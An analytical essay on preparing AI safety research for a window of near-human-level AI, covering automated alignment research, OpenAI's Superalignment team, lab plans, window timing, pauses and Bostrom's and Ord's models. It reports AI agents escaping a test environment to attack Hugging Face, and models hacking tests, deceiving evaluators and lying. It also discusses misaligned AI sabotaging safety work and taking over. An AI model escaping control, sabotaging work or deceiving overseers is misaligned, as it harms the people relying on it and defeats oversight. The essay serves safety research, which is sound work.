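# Preparing safety research for the period of near-human-level AI

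## What the strategy proposes and where it came from

Preparing safety research for the period of near-human-level AI is an AI safety strategy. Near-human-level AI means systems that can do large parts of a skilled researcher's work on their own but do not far exceed the best humans overall. Supporters think that safety research could move much faster once such systems exist, because researchers could study them and use them to help with the study. They also suspect that this favourable period won't last long, so they want to prepare what the research will need before it begins: plans, tests, datasets, software, trained people, and agreements inside companies and governments about who gets the computing power.

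### Alignment, training and agents

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Some of it resembles ordinary security, such as stopping thieves from copying a model or customers from using one to plan a cyberattack. Of the areas of safety research, alignment matters most for the strategy. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes alignment as getting an AI to "try to do the right thing" by human standards. He distinguishes between goal alignment, which is whether the system tries to accomplish its assigned task, and value alignment, which is whether it holds to broader principles, such as honesty, when its instructions conflict or the situation is unlike anything in its training.

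A system can manage part of this and fail at the rest. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a testing environment in the summer of 2026 and attacked the company Hugging Face. According to Pachocki, the agents respected a limit on manipulating people but did other things that plainly went against the spirit of their training.

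Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Post-training, which covers all later training, turns this text predictor into a model that follows instructions, refuses some requests and works through long problems. One early method was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) reports that this training took less than 2% of the computing power used to pretrain the company's GPT-3 model, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback. People preferred the resulting model to one 100 times its size that had only been pretrained.

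Post-training has grown a great deal since then. Developers now mostly use AI judges to reward behaviour that fits a written specification or "constitution". Pachocki thinks this can work very well in the average case but depends heavily on which situations the training covered. Developers also try to draw good conduct out of what the model learned in pretraining, for example with specially written datasets. That effect can weaken when later training pushes the model hard towards difficult objectives, as the model learns to bend its decent-sounding reasoning until it permits whatever reaches the goal.

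An AI agent is a model running inside software that lets it act. It takes a goal, makes a plan, uses tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, checks the results and tries again. Ajeya Cotra, who led technical AI safety grantmaking at the funder Open Philanthropy in 2024, gave two examples in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours: booking a flight, and fixing software by writing tests and running them until it works. Agents already do a good deal of research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, as of mid-August, the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. People still set the priorities, and on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes involved at least one human intervention.

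### The chain of claims

The case for preparing now runs as follows, with the later section that examines each claim in brackets.

1. Some safety work needs capable models, and without them it is impossible or far slower. (*Which safety work to do early and which to leave until later*)
2. There will be a period, the window, in which AI is capable enough to transform safety research and not yet able to escape human correction. (*The window: when it opens, when it closes and how long it lasts*)
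3. The window may be short. (The same section.)
4. Work that people have prepared can start as soon as the window opens, while unprepared work will use up part of the window getting ready. (*What the delay between capabilities and safety research consists of*, followed by the sections on particular kinds of preparation, from tests and datasets to the readiness of institutions)
5. So people should prepare now, beginning with whatever saves the most time. (*Which preparations the evidence supports*)

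The strategy depends mainly on there being a window in which AI can help with alignment research and is still safe to use. OpenAI acknowledged in 2022 that the least capable models able to help with alignment might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned. If that is right, the window doesn't exist, and no number of prepared experiments would make a difference.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues for trying anyway in the 2025 essay *AI for AI Safety*. Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, AI systems help make AI more capable, and the improved systems help further. In the other, AI systems that people can use safely help make more capable systems safe to use. AI labour will go into the capability loop in any case. If safety work moves only at the speed of human researchers, it will probably fall behind quickly unless society holds capabilities back substantially and for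 a long time.

Carlsmith calls the window the "sweet spot", and the plan has roughly five steps: reach it, stay there as long as possible, get useful safety work out of the systems, do a lot of that work, and hope that things are much better afterwards. Better security and monitoring keep a system of given ability correctable for longer, so some preparations could widen the window as well as help people use it.

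Some people reject this order of events and hold that AI labour will stay unhelpful or unsafe until humans have made radical progress on alignment. Carlsmith attributes a stronger version to the leadership of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism about alignment. In that version, ordinary human labour won't suffice either, so the world needs something like a sustained global pause while it finds ways to enhance human abilities. Anyone who believes this has little reason to stockpile experiments for AI systems to run. Carlsmith answers that it would be extremely foolish to give up now on the most powerful tool available, before anyone has made a serious effort to use it well. That seems a fair reply to confident pessimism, though it doesn't show that the tool will work, and Carlsmith doesn't claim that it does.

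### Studying a model and putting it to work

The claim that safety research "needs capable models" can mean two different things, and people often run them together.

Capable models let safety researchers study failures directly. In 2022, researchers could mostly only speculate about how an AI might deceive its overseers, because they had no model like OpenAI's o1 to experiment on. *Alignment is not solved*, a January 2026 essay by the alignment researcher Jan Leike, recalls that among the early models trained with scaled-up reinforcement learning, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was prone to hacking its test cases, o1 showed high rates of deception in evaluations, and OpenAI's o3 often lied. Researchers can get somewhat ahead of events by deliberately training a model to misbehave and checking whether their methods catch it, but they still need a model capable of the misbehaviour in question.

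A capable model can also do research. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes agents that propose ideas, run experiments and iterate on the open problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents outperformed human researchers on this problem. The team built the agents because it had far more promising research directions than people to pursue them.

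One experiment can use AI both to do the research and as the thing being studied. In August 2026, Anthropic reported having Claude Sonnet 5 try to fix alignment failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, before most of its alignment training. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours, and the best of them brought the early version's alignment scores close to those of the released version.

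Researchers need to prepare differently for studying AI than for using it as a worker. They can learn a lot from studying a model that nobody trusts, and one caught lying is especially useful to study, but it would be a bad choice for doing the research. Cotra points out that a misaligned AI would have reason to do bad work on alignment, and just as much reason to do bad work on defences against biological weapons if it wanted to keep the option of threatening people with them. Humans could check everything it produces, but that would slow the research. If they stop checking, they may be giving the AI the power to take over. So using AI as a worker requires reliable ways of grading its output, whereas studying it mainly requires early access to the newest models. The two uses may also become possible years apart, because a model can show a dangerous tendency long before it can run a research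 project on that tendency.

### From "final crunch time" to Superalignment

The idea dates back to at least 2021, when Eli Tyre, a writer on LessWrong, took up the claim that most of the useful alignment work would happen in the last few years before transformative AI, when people could see what the systems looked like. Tyre's post, *How Do We Prepare for Final Crunch Time?*, asked what people could do in the meantime to make those years go well. Cotra now uses "crunch time" more narrowly, for the period when AI is rapidly speeding up AI research, and the window may open before then.

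In August 2022 Leike, then at OpenAI, wrote a statement for the company with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu that gave AI the central role in alignment research. They thought it would probably be very difficult to find an alignment method that keeps working however capable AI becomes. They proposed the more modest goal of building a system that could make faster and better progress on alignment research than humans can. They expected this system to be easier to align than a general-purpose one because it would need human-level ability only in the relevant fields.

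The proposal also assumed that judging alignment research is much easier than producing it, so that humans could gradually move from doing the research to reviewing it. There was a little evidence that AI could help with the judging. On one summarisation task, people found 50% more flaws in a model's output when they had critical comments written by a model. Finding flaws in a summary is very different from finding them in a research programme, and much of the later argument is about that difference. The proposal acknowledged that the models of 2022 were not yet good enough to be research assistants, but said it was "important to get started ahead of time".

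Leike called such a system an "alignment MVP", after the start-up term "minimal viable product". Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* uses the label for AI that does this research at or above the level of top human experts. When the proposal appeared on the Alignment Forum as *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one commenter judged that getting good alignment research out of early AI systems was about as important as doing the research directly. The commenter still wanted people to do alignment work in advance, because delegation could fail in so many ways and because, if alignment is the most important task to automate, doing a lot of it by hand is a good way to learn how.

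In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to carry out the proposal. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced that the team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's cofounder and chief scientist at the time, would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. The team would train this researcher using AI systems that evaluate other AI systems. It would also automate the search for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the model, then test the procedure on models it had deliberately made misaligned. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast episode from the same month, summarises the plan as working out how to build a trustworthy AI researcher, then using it to solve the rest of the problem. The team gave itself four years, which would have run to mid-2027, and OpenAI promised it 20%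 of the computing power the company had secured by then.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen anonymous sources who said that the team never got close to the promised share and that managers routinely rejected its requests for extra processors. One source said that nobody had defined how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant a fifth of the total every year, or almost nothing until the fourth year. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

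The team did publish some research, including experiments in December 2023 on weaker models supervising stronger ones, the problem Wen and colleagues later gave their agents. The team's end is therefore poor evidence about whether AI can do alignment research, but better evidence about preparing for it by promising resources with no agreed way to measure them. That preparation failed years before the automated researcher was due.

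### What the companies now plan

By 2026 the idea had gone from one team's bet to a near-consensus among the leading developers. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the stated safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all involve increasingly using AI systems in safety work as those systems improve. Some of the plans are more explicit than others about expecting a distinct crunch time.

OpenAI relies on the idea most openly. Pachocki lists three "north stars" for the company, and the first includes building an automated AI researcher and "iterating with it on the alignment problem". OpenAI believes it has already reached an earlier goal, a "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. It aims to build the full researcher by March 2028, but adds that it cannot assume progress in alignment and safety will keep pace.

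The commitments in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* are more piecemeal. By January 2027 the company wants an internal programme that attacks its own safeguards more effectively than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty scheme, probably with much of the work automated. It also wants AI to investigate misuse with little or no human involvement, and to search records of the company's AI development for signs of sabotage. In the August report on Sonnet and Opus, Anthropic went further and suggested that Claude might one day align its stronger successors directly.

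Google DeepMind's main statement, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), is more reserved. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the paper contrasts the company's strategy with OpenAI's and treats automated alignment research as a supporting tool rather than the central goal. The company does want AI to help with oversight, for example through debates in which models criticise each other's answers so that errors are easier to spot.

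Cotra's generalisation holds, but the companies depend on AI researchers to quite different degrees. If AI turns out to be untrustworthy as a researcher, OpenAI loses a large part of its plan, whereas Google DeepMind loses a useful way to speed up its work.

Kahn finds the reasoning at OpenAI circular, because Pachocki's strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is that they are needed to defend against the dangers of other AI. Kahn also thinks this argument fits poorly with Pachocki's support for voluntary slowdowns. Cotra is less troubled by the circularity, since people have often used a technology to contain the harms it caused. Cars helped criminals, for example, but police use them too. Cotra worries more that the companies will never move much of their AI labour to safety. The comparison with cars is limited, however, because police forces had decades to get used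 to cars, and AI systems, unlike cars, might have a reason to sabotage the people using them. Using AI to defend against AI is harmless only if there is a stage at which the systems are good enough to help and people can still correct them.

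## The window: when it opens, when it closes and how long it lasts

Carlsmith defines that stage by two conditions. First, AI systems must be able to radically improve how humanity handles the alignment problem, if people can get them to do the work. Second, any attempt by the systems to disempower humanity must have at most a trivial chance of success, given the precautions people have taken. The window opens when AI meets the first condition and closes when it stops meeting the second.

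Both thresholds depend on the people and security around the model as well as its abilities, so no benchmark score can show when the window opens or closes. A model that could do excellent alignment research is no help if nobody can get it to do that research or tell good research from bad. The same model might be able to escape from a carelessly run data centre but not from a well-guarded one.

The window also opens at different times for different jobs. Carlsmith suggests that AI may help people coordinate before it can help with alignment research. Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research expects AI to take on much of the technical work on tests and monitoring before it can help much to work out which threats matter.

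The window is followed by what Carlsmith calls the "spicy zone", in which AI systems could disempower humanity and people rely on them choosing not to. People could still use AI for safety work in this zone, but monitoring and restricting the systems would no longer be enough, so they would need to have made real progress on shaping the systems' motivations. The danger grows as the systems have more and easier routes to power, and as fewer of them would have to cooperate to succeed. Carlsmith expects anyone building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans, to enter this zone eventually.

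A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that its categories fit the current debate about AI better than they fit the systems themselves. For example, Carlsmith treats capability as a single scale and asks what level a developer can deploy safely. That level is much lower for a company that makes ordinary mistakes than for one that does everything right, and humanity's survival depends on all the developers at once. Carlsmith accepted that the essay might rely too much on the existing debate, but defended the simplifications as reasonable for the sake of clarity. The point about multiple developers still matters in practice, because a careful company could be well inside the window while a careless one with an equally capable model has already left it.

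### When the window is narrow or missing

The two thresholds may coincide or come in the wrong order, the possibility OpenAI acknowledged in 2022. There might also be a sizeable gap between them that developers cross too fast to use. The window's length depends on the size of the gap and the speed of progress, and AI that does AI research could greatly increase that speed. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that progress people expected over 10, 20 or 30 years might then arrive in a year or two, or even in six months.

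In Cotra's most extreme case, a system crosses some threshold of generality and becomes superintelligent within days or weeks. People probably wouldn't notice before it was too late. Prepared experiments would be useless because nobody would have time to run them.

In another of Cotra's cases, AI becomes extremely good at AI research and at nothing else. For example, it might only be able to help the next model learn from less data. Everyone could then know for six months or a year that superintelligence was approaching, and have plenty of AI labour, without being able to use any of it for safety. The host, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that such a narrow system isn't very threatening in itself. Cotra agreed that the danger would come at the end, when the narrow systems happened to find a training method that produced something general very quickly.

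This case seems less likely for technical safety research than for other protective work. Much of that research looks like ordinary machine learning, and Cotra's friends who get large speed-ups from AI are safety researchers. Cotra worries more about policy design, negotiation and moral philosophy, where it is harder to give a model quick and reliable feedback during training. People could partly remedy this by directing an AI that is good at AI research to fill the gaps in its own skills.

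Wiblin raised a third possibility, that AI becomes able to cause harm before it can prevent it. A specialised model might become very good at designing viruses before any model could work out countermeasures, which require an understanding of medicine and society. People would then need defences that don't depend on AI's help. Cotra gave stockpiles of protective equipment and vaccines as an example, because they take a long time to build and AI might not be much better than people at building them.

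Hobbhahn describes a much more favorable case, in which AI reaches roughly the productivity of a top researcher and stays there for a while, so people can run many thousands of copies. People should be able to monitor and control each copy, since it is only about as capable as one human. That inference is weaker than it looks, because thousands of copies working together may be much harder to control than one, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were a swarm.

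### How long it might last

Cotra thinks the strategy can work only if the window exists, people notice as they approach it, and it lasts at least six months or a year even if nobody takes drastic steps to slow down. It has to last that long so that people have time to recognise what is happening and redirect AI labour before the systems become uncontrollable.

Cotra expects by default that vastly superhuman AI will arrive about 12 months after AI research is automated, though in the interview Cotra also mentioned six months, 18 months and two years. Hobbhahn finds it quite plausible that a period of 3 months to 3 years will largely determine whether AI becomes the best or the worst technology humanity has built. This is because events may become more chaotic as capabilities accelerate, with a lot depending on a few rushed decisions.

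These figures are judgements, and they measure slightly different things. Cotra's 12 months start at crunch time, so the window is longer if AI becomes useful for safety research earlier. Hobbhahn's range covers the period in which the outcome gets settled, which could begin before or after the window opens.

Preparation matters more the shorter the window is, until the window is too short for even a prepared field to finish its work. An unprepared field that needed six months to get its tests, software and staff in order would lose a sixth of a three-year window, half of a one-year window and all of a three-month window.

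People could also lose time by failing to notice that the window has opened. Cotra doesn't expect benchmarks to show this reliably, because models keep reaching top scores without becoming a threat to the world. Cotra would rather know what share of a company's code changes were both mostly written and mostly reviewed by AI, since requiring human approval for everything limits how fast progress can go. The clearest signal would be a company finding that it was making discoveries faster than before, but Cotra admits that this signal would come very late. Companies also have reasons not to disclose their rate of progress, since a high rate invites competitors to copy them and a low one disappoints investors.

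### Whether it has already opened

The evidence from late 2026 is mixed. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

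About seven weeks later, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded different, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement For Latest AI Capability* (Faridi, 2026) traces the remark to the *Financial Times*.

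The two statements conflict less than they seem to. "Recursive self-improvement" here includes AI that helps scientists design, train and debug the next models, and AI can do a lot of that without changing the overall trend. The situation may also have changed during the autumn. But the October report deserves more weight because it included measurements, whereas Kavukcuoglu was explaining the lab's improved standing against its competitors.

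The evidence of acceleration is stronger at OpenAI. In November the company published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The text in this case was OpenAI's own code. The evaluation group METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the resources used in training, would have suggested a slowdown.

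This result is striking, but it comes from one company and one kind of text. A sevenfold faster fall in loss also does not mean that useful abilities grow seven times faster. The result is evidence more about how long the window will last than about whether it has opened. If AI labour is causing the acceleration, capabilities may cover the remaining distance quickly.

The research group Epoch AI tested something closer to the first threshold. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), it gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data center. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. On research tasks, the models reused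 existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a problem for people who might want to use them as reviewers.

Epoch's tasks are not alignment research, and AI can transform a field without matching the people who work in it. Work that falls a little short is valuable mainly when people can find its faults with little effort. By April, Wen and colleagues' agents had already outperformed human researchers on alignment problems that a computer can score. So the window seems to have opened in 2026 for safety work that can be scored automatically. AI is still too weak at choosing ideas and judging results for the window to have opened for other safety work.

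None of this evidence suggests that a 2026 system has reached the other threshold, the ability to disempower humanity. The Hugging Face attack shows that developers don't fully control the systems they run, but OpenAI was still able to investigate its agents afterwards and report what they had done.

### Slowing down inside the window

The window may be short, so an obvious response is to lengthen it. Carlsmith argues that if people can hold back AI development only to a limited extent, they should consider doing so during the window. In an earlier pause, human researchers would work mostly without AI help, and in a later one they would work beside systems that could already take over.

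Carlsmith also sees problems with this argument. The amount of restraint available may not be fixed, because an early pause could build coalitions, inspection systems and practice that make later pauses easier. People also have good reason to distrust anyone who races towards dangerous AI while promising to stop at the last moment.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists many ways a pause can go wrong. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse the next one. Development may move to less scrupulous companies or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so that capabilities jump when it ends. A short moratorium may also become a permanent ban.

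**Partial pauses.** Cotra's suggestion of a partial pause avoids some of these problems. By default, nearly all AI labour would go into making AI more capable, and a full pause would reduce that share to zero. Cotra points out that the share could fall anywhere in between, and that the labour people take away from capabilities is the labour they need for protective work. If the warning signs were clear, Cotra would want a transition that would otherwise take one year to take 10 or 20, and would prefer slow progress throughout to a 10-year stop followed by a jump.

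A company that slowed down alone would let a rival catch up. A shared limit on capability work would be much harder to check than a full stop, because someone would have to examine how each company used its AI labour, and the difference between safety and capability research is often unclear.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legal requirements that include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers let a much stronger model help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competition.

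That may be a fair worry about the wider package, but the wait itself would burden the leading developers most, since they have much stronger models. A bigger problem is that it adds so little time. Four such waits would add 8 to 12 months, and only if the developers wouldn't have spent that time on testing anyway. Sixty days is enough to run existing tests but probably not to invent new ones, so a rule like this would work much better if the tests were prepared in advance.

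In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Building these tools would be a form of preparation because they would make it possible to slow down later, but they would buy time only if governments used them. Bostrom's worries about enforcement also apply here. Some parties to an agreement may cheat, and a control system strong enough to catch them could push the world toward totalitarianism.

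The longest delay is in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario also known as Plan A, in which the US and Chinese governments push superintelligence back from 2030 to 2040. The nonprofit presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release in July.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by someone who contributed some of the scenario's text, explains how the deal would work. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones and move them into data centres that both sides can audit. From the early 2030s they raise a shared ceiling on capabilities. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the top human geniuses and put enormous numbers of these systems to work on alignment. Because they don't assume the systems are trustworthy, they keep them in sealed data centres, have AIs from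 other companies and countries watch them, and test the security constantly. The post puts the pause at about ten years, but the scenario's dates leave only about five.

This is about the longest window anyone proposes, and the post explains why it can't last forever. Treaties break down, as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did after barely two years. The planners expect to find 98.5% of existing chips, and calculate that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to set off its own intelligence explosion. Meanwhile, better chips and algorithms would gradually make dangerous AI possible on small, easily hidden machines. All of this suggests finishing within a decade or two.

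Semafor reports that AI accelerationists have criticised the plan because they don't accept that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement, who admired the scenario, objected that it seems to assume political leaders will see AI and China the way AI safety researchers do by 2028. The reader thought that a government alarmed enough to make such a deal might take over the AI companies instead. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, thinks alignment is probably solvable but "probably not in time", according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with him.

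Some people would stop AI development well before Plan A does. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a group of countries in limiting the size of training runs and restricting dangerous research, while letting people keep using today's safe applications. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders doubt that AI labour can solve alignment. Stopping early gives up little if those leaders are right, but if AI can do the work safely, it gives up much of the help that Plan A depends on.

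### Bostrom's model of the pause

Bostrom tries to calculate how long a pause should be. He considers only the interests of people alive now. Waiting makes the launch of superintelligence safer, but people keep dying of ordinary causes that superintelligence might cure.

In the simplest version, people face a yearly risk of death $m_0$ of 1 in 40 before the launch and $m_1$ of 1 in 1,400 after a successful one. The launch would kill everyone with probability $p_0$ if it happened today. Safety work reduces that probability by a fixed fraction $g$ each year, which corresponds to a continuous rate $r = -\ln(1-g)$. The wait that gives people the most expected years of life is

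$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}$$

If the formula gives a negative number, people should launch at once. Here is what it gives for two levels of initial risk:

| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait at 20% initial risk | Best wait at 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 14 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 14 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.9 years |

At an initial risk of 20%, it is worth waiting longest when safety work progresses at a moderate pace. If the work is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it is very fast, it is finished soon.

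A later version lets the speed of safety work change over time. Bostrom assumes moderate progress before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, because researchers can't yet study the system that matters. Once it exists, he assumes very rapid progress for weeks to months, then fast progress for about a year. Progress then returns to roughly its earlier pace for several years and finally becomes very slow. On this schedule, the best pause after AGI arrives often lasts months or a few years. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The first half is an argument for hastening capable AI.

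The burst is an assumption of the model. Bostrom gives sensible reasons for it, namely that researchers will have the real system to examine and can use its abilities in their work. But people give the same reasons for expecting a useful window, so the model shows what to do if there is one and isn't separate evidence that there will be. Someone who expects AI to be useless or treacherous as a researcher would assume a much smaller burst and get a different answer.

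The model may also understate the risk of the pause. It assumes that an AI catastrophe can happen only at launch, so researchers can study a finished AGI for as long as they like without it escaping. Bostrom does consider a more dangerous world during the pause, but he represents the danger as a higher ordinary death rate. If an unreleased system could break out, each extra month of study would add risk, and the best pause might be shorter. Counting future generations would favor a longer pause, because extinction would then mean losing far more than the lives of people alive today.

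In another version, researchers don't know how risky the system is and learn about it from tests. The best policy is to launch quickly if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. The tests can identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. Bostrom stresses that they help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

Bostrom's model leaves out the effect of preparation, which matters most to anyone deciding what to prepare. It fixes the speed of the burst in advance, so the speed is the same whether or not researchers spent the previous years getting ready. In reality, they might spend the first weeks with an AGI arguing over what to test and writing the software to do it, when Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest.

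## Which safety work to do early and which to leave until later

Safety researchers could decide what to test, and write the software for it, years before they have an AGI to study. But they would be guessing what the system will be like, and a lot of their work might turn out to be useless. The philosopher Toby Ord examined this trade-off for existential risks in general (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential) in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), with AI as one of his examples.

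### Ord's five factors

Ord starts from the idea that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell how likely it is, what form it will take and what would help. Someone might spend a decade on making self-improving AI safe and then learn that a different risk was more serious, that policy work would have done more good, or that mainstream AI researchers were going to solve the problem anyway. She would have achieved more by waiting until she could tell which problem to work on. Other things being equal, an hour of work is worth more the later it is done.

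Ord describes other effects that favour early work. One is course setting. A field heading in the wrong direction gains more from turning round early, so it should think about its direction first. Another is self-improvement, which includes education, better management and anything else that lastingly increases what a person or organisation can do. A degree, for example, is worth more at the start of a career than at the end. A third is growth, meaning work that brings in more workers or money later. Ord thinks an hour spent early on persuading other people to join a cause could very well lead to a hundred extra hours of work, although a movement that grows too fast may change its values or collapse.

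The last effect is serial depth, the number of steps that people must finish one after another to complete a piece of work. Builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many builders there are. If averting a risk takes a long chain of new research, that research may have to start early. Ord was less certain of this effect than of the others, because the examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most.

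Ord guessed that specific research done in 2014 might have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, while work on the field's growth or direction might produce ten times as much value. These rough figures depend on how far away the risk was. In a survey of 174 experts that Ord cites, the median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among a subgroup of leading researchers. With 25 to 35 years to go, Ord recommended a decade of mostly building up the field and working out its direction, followed by more research on specific risks. He made exceptions for early research that would show whether a risk was credible, win academic respect or stop a movement from becoming too abstract, but he valued that research mainly for its effect on the field's growth and direction.

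### What a short horizon changes

Ord's decade ended in 2024, so direct research is now due even on his original schedule. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay published by the research organisation Forethought in 2026, his median date for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. The experts gave a similar date in 2014, but theirs was 26 years away at the time and his was 12.

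Ord uses "transformative AI" to mean roughly AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific progress. The window closes at about that point but opens earlier, so people preparing for it have less time than Ord's median suggests. For research that a computer can score, the window seems to have opened already, which leaves no time to prepare. Each of the five factors looks different if the horizon is, say, four years.

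Nearsightedness is less of a problem now that researchers have models that lie in evaluations and hack their test cases, because they are less likely to pick the wrong risk. But Ord's "less than a tenth" also rested on the possibility that later tools could make the work easier. That reason gets stronger near the window, when the tools are improving fast. Even a researcher who understands the problem could waste 2026 on a job that an agent could do in a week in 2028.

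Some people think the field is still badly nearsighted. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that superintelligence will come from "brain-like AGI", which is very different from language models, and that probably more than 95% of the people working on alignment, safety and governance focus on language models. If Byrnes is right, tests built around today's models may have little to do with the dangerous systems, and Ord's original discount still applies to those tests.

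If AI greatly multiplies the amount of safety research, course setting will keep much of its value even when few years remain to benefit from a better direction, because those years will contain most of the safety research ever done. A month spent on the wrong problem during that period could waste more work than a year spent on the wrong problem in 2014.

Short timelines reduce the value of self-improvement and growth the most. Money that earns 3% a year grows by about an eighth in four years. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community, which has supplied a lot of AI safety's money and people, at 10% to 25% a year. At 10%, a community grows almost elevenfold in 25 years, about the size of the advantage Ord had in mind, but by less than half in four years. At 25%, it grows only 2.4-fold in four years.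 Someone who starts a PhD now might finish too late, whereas a month spent learning to direct AI agents could be useful almost at once.

Saved money may achieve more than its rate of return suggests. Forethought points out that once an AI can do a particular job, a funder can employ as many equally skilled copies as it can afford, without having to find them first. This gives funders, but not researchers, a reason to hold something back. By Forethought's rough estimate, funding aimed at preventing an AI takeover achieves more if AI research becomes fully automated around 2035 than if this happens by 2027. Experienced researchers who can start at once probably achieve more if it happens by 2027.

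Serial depth matters much more on a short horizon. A two-year chain of steps would take up less than a tenth of the time Ord thought was available, but half of a four-year horizon. Longer chains may not fit at all. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives a toy model of this in *A note about differential technological development*. In the model, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can split 900 of them into five-year pieces and work on them in parallel. The other 100 form four pieces of 25 years each, and nobody can finish any of those sooner. If AGI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years is fatal, even if doing so completes all 900 years of the divisible work.

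With four years left, researchers can't finish a 25-year project unless AI shortens it. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Trammell (2026) gives reasons to expect a limit on how much AI can shorten research. Some computations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips let researchers run more experiments at once but don't make any one finish sooner. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than human ones, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and read each other's records. But today's copies share the same biases, and Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. How much AI can shorten research is an open question that people have hardly studied.

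Slow projects can still be worth doing. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect and that there is about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI coming first, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. He guesses that someone whose best option takes 5 to 10 years to produce results should stick with it about half the time. In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, he agreed that work aimed at short horizons is more concrete and more neglected, but still wanted a balanced portfolio. His reasoning seems right for a book about AI in general. A set of tests that has to be ready when the window opens is more likely to come too late, because the window opens before the transformative AI that Ord uses as his deadline.

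### The argument for waiting

If so much work gains value by coming later, perhaps people should save nearly everything for the window. The economist Robin Hanson defended a general version of this view in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), and the prospect of AI research assistants adds another premise. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Later researchers will understand the problem better.
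2. They will have real systems to test, and people are much better at anticipating problems in concrete designs than in abstract descriptions.
3. They will have AI to help them.
4. Resources that people save today will buy more later.
5. Warning signs will appear early enough for people to spend what they have saved.
6. So people should save most of their resources until then.

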